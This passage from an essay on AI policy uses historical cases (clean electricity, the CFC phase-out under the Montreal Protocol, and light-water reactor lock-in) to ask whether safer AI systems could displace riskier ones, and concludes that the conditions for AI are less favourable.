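Electricity should be one of the easiest markets in which to displace a dangerous technology, since a kettle works equally well on solar and coal power. A safer AI system rarely matches a riskier one so closely. Demand for AI is also growing much faster than electricity use, which rose by about 3 percent in 2025.

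Energy is a poor guide to AI in two respects. Burning 1 percent less coal reduces the harm from coal by roughly 1 percent, but a single dangerous AI system might be enough to cause a catastrophe, so partial displacement could be worth much less in AI. Solar panels are also very little help in building a coal-fired power station, whereas a language model assistant contains most of what a developer needs to build an agent.

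### Refrigerants that destroy ozone

Early refrigerators used chemicals such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide, which could poison people if they leaked. Around 1930, General Motors and the chemical company DuPont introduced chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) as a safer substitute, since they do not burn and are far less toxic. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine there. The chlorine destroys ozone, which protects living things from ultraviolet radiation.

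| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1978 | The United States bans CFCs in most aerosol sprays |
| About 1980 | DuPont cuts back its research on replacement refrigerants |
| 1985 | British scientists report a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica |
| September 1986 | DuPont announces support for international limits on CFCs |
| September 1987 | Governments agree the Montreal Protocol, which would halve CFC use by the end of the 1990s |
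| March 1988 | DuPont says it will stop making CFCs |
| 1990 | Governments strengthen the treaty into a complete phase-out, and the first large factories for a replacement refrigerant start up |
| 1996 | Rich countries end nearly all CFC production |

Aerosol manufacturers came closest to switching away from CFCs without a law. They could use cheap hydrocarbons or a simple pump instead, and many American customers stopped buying CFC sprays after the 1974 warning about the ozone layer. Johnson Wax, a large manufacturer, stopped using CFCs in 1975. But CFC use in refrigeration, air conditioning, foam and electronics cleaning grew every year, and by the mid-1980s world production was back near its 1974 level.

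Refrigerants were harder to replace. Chemists had known for decades about HFC-134a, which was later used in most new refrigerators and car air conditioners, and DuPont studied it as a possible replacement in the 1970s. It would cost several times as much as the CFC it would replace, it needed different lubricants and equipment, and it cooled no better. Once regulation began to look unlikely, around 1980, DuPont had little reason to keep working on a substitute that had no market.

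DuPont began supporting limits on CFCs before governments agreed the Montreal Protocol, but only after negotiations had begun and some kind of limit looked likely. The company made about a quarter of the world's CFCs and was well placed to develop replacements. James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe argued in a 1997 article that DuPont came to see regulation as a commercial opportunity, because limits would push customers towards newer and more profitable chemicals.

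Evidence of damage mattered too. In early March 1988 DuPont's chairman told US senators that the science did not justify drastic cuts. Later that month a panel of scientists reported that ozone was also declining over the northern hemisphere, and within days DuPont announced it would stop making CFCs.

Safer refrigerants replaced dangerous ones mainly because of the law, but the prospect of a substitute made the law much easier to accept. DuPont had said that replacements could be ready in about five years if companies had a reason to develop them, so governments could demand cuts without asking anyone to give up refrigeration. The treaty guaranteed customers for the replacements, and factories began to produce them roughly on that schedule.

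The Montreal Protocol also kept rivals from taking up the CFC production that others dropped. It restricted CFC trade with countries that stayed out, gave poorer countries more time to phase the chemicals out and, from 1990, helped them pay for the switch. Every country eventually joined, and production of the ozone-depleting chemicals it controls has fallen by about 99 percent. Some producers still cheated. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising again, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell, probably because the authorities there acted.

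The replacement, HFC-134a, does not deplete the ozone layer, but over a century a tonne of it warms the climate more than a thousand times as much as a tonne of carbon dioxide. In 2016 governments extended the Montreal Protocol to cut HFCs as well.

The CFC phase-out is an encouraging precedent for Aguirre's proposed legal limits on AGI, and for Bengio's hope that a proven safe design would make regulation easier. A leading AI company might well support strict limits if it had a substitute ready and its rivals did not. But CFCs brought in only about 2 percent of DuPont's revenue, whereas AI is nearly the whole business of OpenAI and Anthropic. Regulators could also define a CFC by its chemical formula and detect it in the air, but they have no comparable test for AGI.

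Sandberg finds that bans work better when demand is low and production requires large, visible facilities. CFCs came from large factories, and hardly anyone needed them once replacements were on sale. Frontier AI also needs large facilities, at least for now, in the form of data centres, but a great many people want what it can do.

### How light-water reactors shut out their rivals

A light-water reactor uses ordinary water to cool its fuel and slow the neutrons that keep the nuclear reaction going. In the 1950s engineers also had designs that used heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen, and others that used graphite with gas cooling. Nobody knew which would make the best power station. Light-water reactors now provide about nine-tenths of the world's nuclear capacity. The economist Robin Cowan explained how this happened in a 1990 study in the *Journal of Economic History*.

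Cowan traces light water's lead to the US Navy, which wanted a compact reactor for submarines and put most of its effort into light water. The Navy's second nuclear submarine used a reactor cooled by liquid sodium, but the system leaked, and the Navy replaced it with light water. A power station on land has little need for a compact reactor, but the US government wanted a civilian reactor quickly, partly for Cold War prestige, and the naval design was the one engineers already knew how to build. The first full-scale American nuclear power station, at Shippingport in Pennsylvania, opened in 1957 with a reactor adapted from a project for an aircraft carrier.

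General Electric and Westinghouse, which had both worked on naval reactors, sold about a dozen civilian power stations at fixed prices in the mid-1960s. They lost heavily on these contracts, but the low prices persuaded other electricity companies that light-water reactors were cheap and proven. American support helped the design spread in Europe, and in 1969 France abandoned its own gas-cooled design in favor of light-water reactors.

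In Cowan's account, people improve whichever design they build and learn how good it is, while the merits of the others remain uncertain. Suppose the first plant of design A costs 100, the first of design B costs 90, and each doubling of the number built cuts the cost by 10 percent. The 16th plant of design A would then cost about 66. Design B would reach that price with its eighth plant, but somebody would first have to buy seven more expensive ones, and no single electricity company wants to do that. In practice, American reactors became more expensive from the 1970s onwards, so the leading design's advantage came more from suppliers, trained staff and regulators who knew the design than from falling costs.

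Cowan cites evidence that the rival designs may have been better, but it is hard to tell whether any of them was safer. Supporters of gas-cooled reactors point out that a graphite core heats up slowly if cooling fails, which gives operators more time. A light-water core can start to melt within hours, as one did at Three Mile Island in 1979. But the reactors that caught fire at Windscale in 1957 and Chernobyl in 1986 both contained graphite. Light water won because the Navy's needs gave it a head start, and that advantage did not depend on how safe the design was.

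Lock-in can also help the dominant technology displace a worse one. Sweden and France built light-water reactors very quickly between the 1960s and the 1990s, and settling on one design probably helped France do so. In *Potential for Worldwide Displacement of Fossil-Fuel Electricity by Nuclear Energy*, Qvist and Brook (2015) estimate that the world could replace all its coal- and gas-fired electricity in less than a decade if it built reactors at the same rate per person. On more cautious assumptions, they expect it to take about three decades.

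Programmers may be AI's equivalent of the Navy, since they were among the first customers to pay for agents on a large scale. Developers responded by training agents to finish long coding tasks with little supervision, the same skill agents need to automate AI research. Later customers, such as hospitals or schools, will mostly get systems that descend from these agents, even if another kind would be safer for them.

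However, lock-in is probably weaker in AI than in nuclear power. A reactor takes years to license and runs for decades, while AI developers replace their models within months. The leading laboratories moved from game-playing agents to language models in about five years. Governments can also sustain an alternative by funding it. Canada paid to develop its own heavy-water reactor, which it still relies on, and is now one of the two governments funding Bengio's work on Scientist AI.

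### The conditions that mattered

| | How close the substitute was | Whether law closed off the older product | Whether total demand grew | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Identical for users, though wind and sunshine vary | In few places | Yes | Partial displacement, with a slight fall in fossil generation in 2025 |
| Aerosol sprays | Close and cheap | Yes, in the US from 1978 | Yes, for other uses of CFCs | American sprays switched, but world CFC production recovered |
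| Refrigerants | Close but more expensive | Yes, eventually everywhere | Yes | Almost complete displacement |
| Reactors | Close, but less developed | No | Yes | The early design kept most of the market |

Total demand grew in every case, but the consequences depended on the law. People bought far more refrigerators and air conditioners after 1987, and because the Montreal Protocol limited CFCs, the extra demand went to the replacements. Few governments capped fossil fuels, so most of the clean electricity met growing demand instead of replacing fossil generation. In nuclear power, growing demand strengthened the lead of light water reactors, because each new order gave their builders experience that builders of rival designs did not get.

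A close substitute alone was not enough to displace CFCs. Spray manufacturers switched early because the alternatives were cheap. The replacement refrigerant worked as well as the CFC, but it cost more and its benefit went to everyone on Earth instead of the buyer, so it took a law to get it adopted. Without a close substitute, even a good law is expensive. In the model Clancy describes, if nothing can replace fossil fuels, the best available policy permanently slows economic growth.

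AI currently faces the less favourable conditions from these cases. Safer systems can match riskier ones at answering questions, but not at doing whole jobs. No law bans the riskier systems, and demand is growing far faster than it ever did for electricity or refrigeration. The displacement rate for AI could therefore easily be lower than the rates York found for energy.
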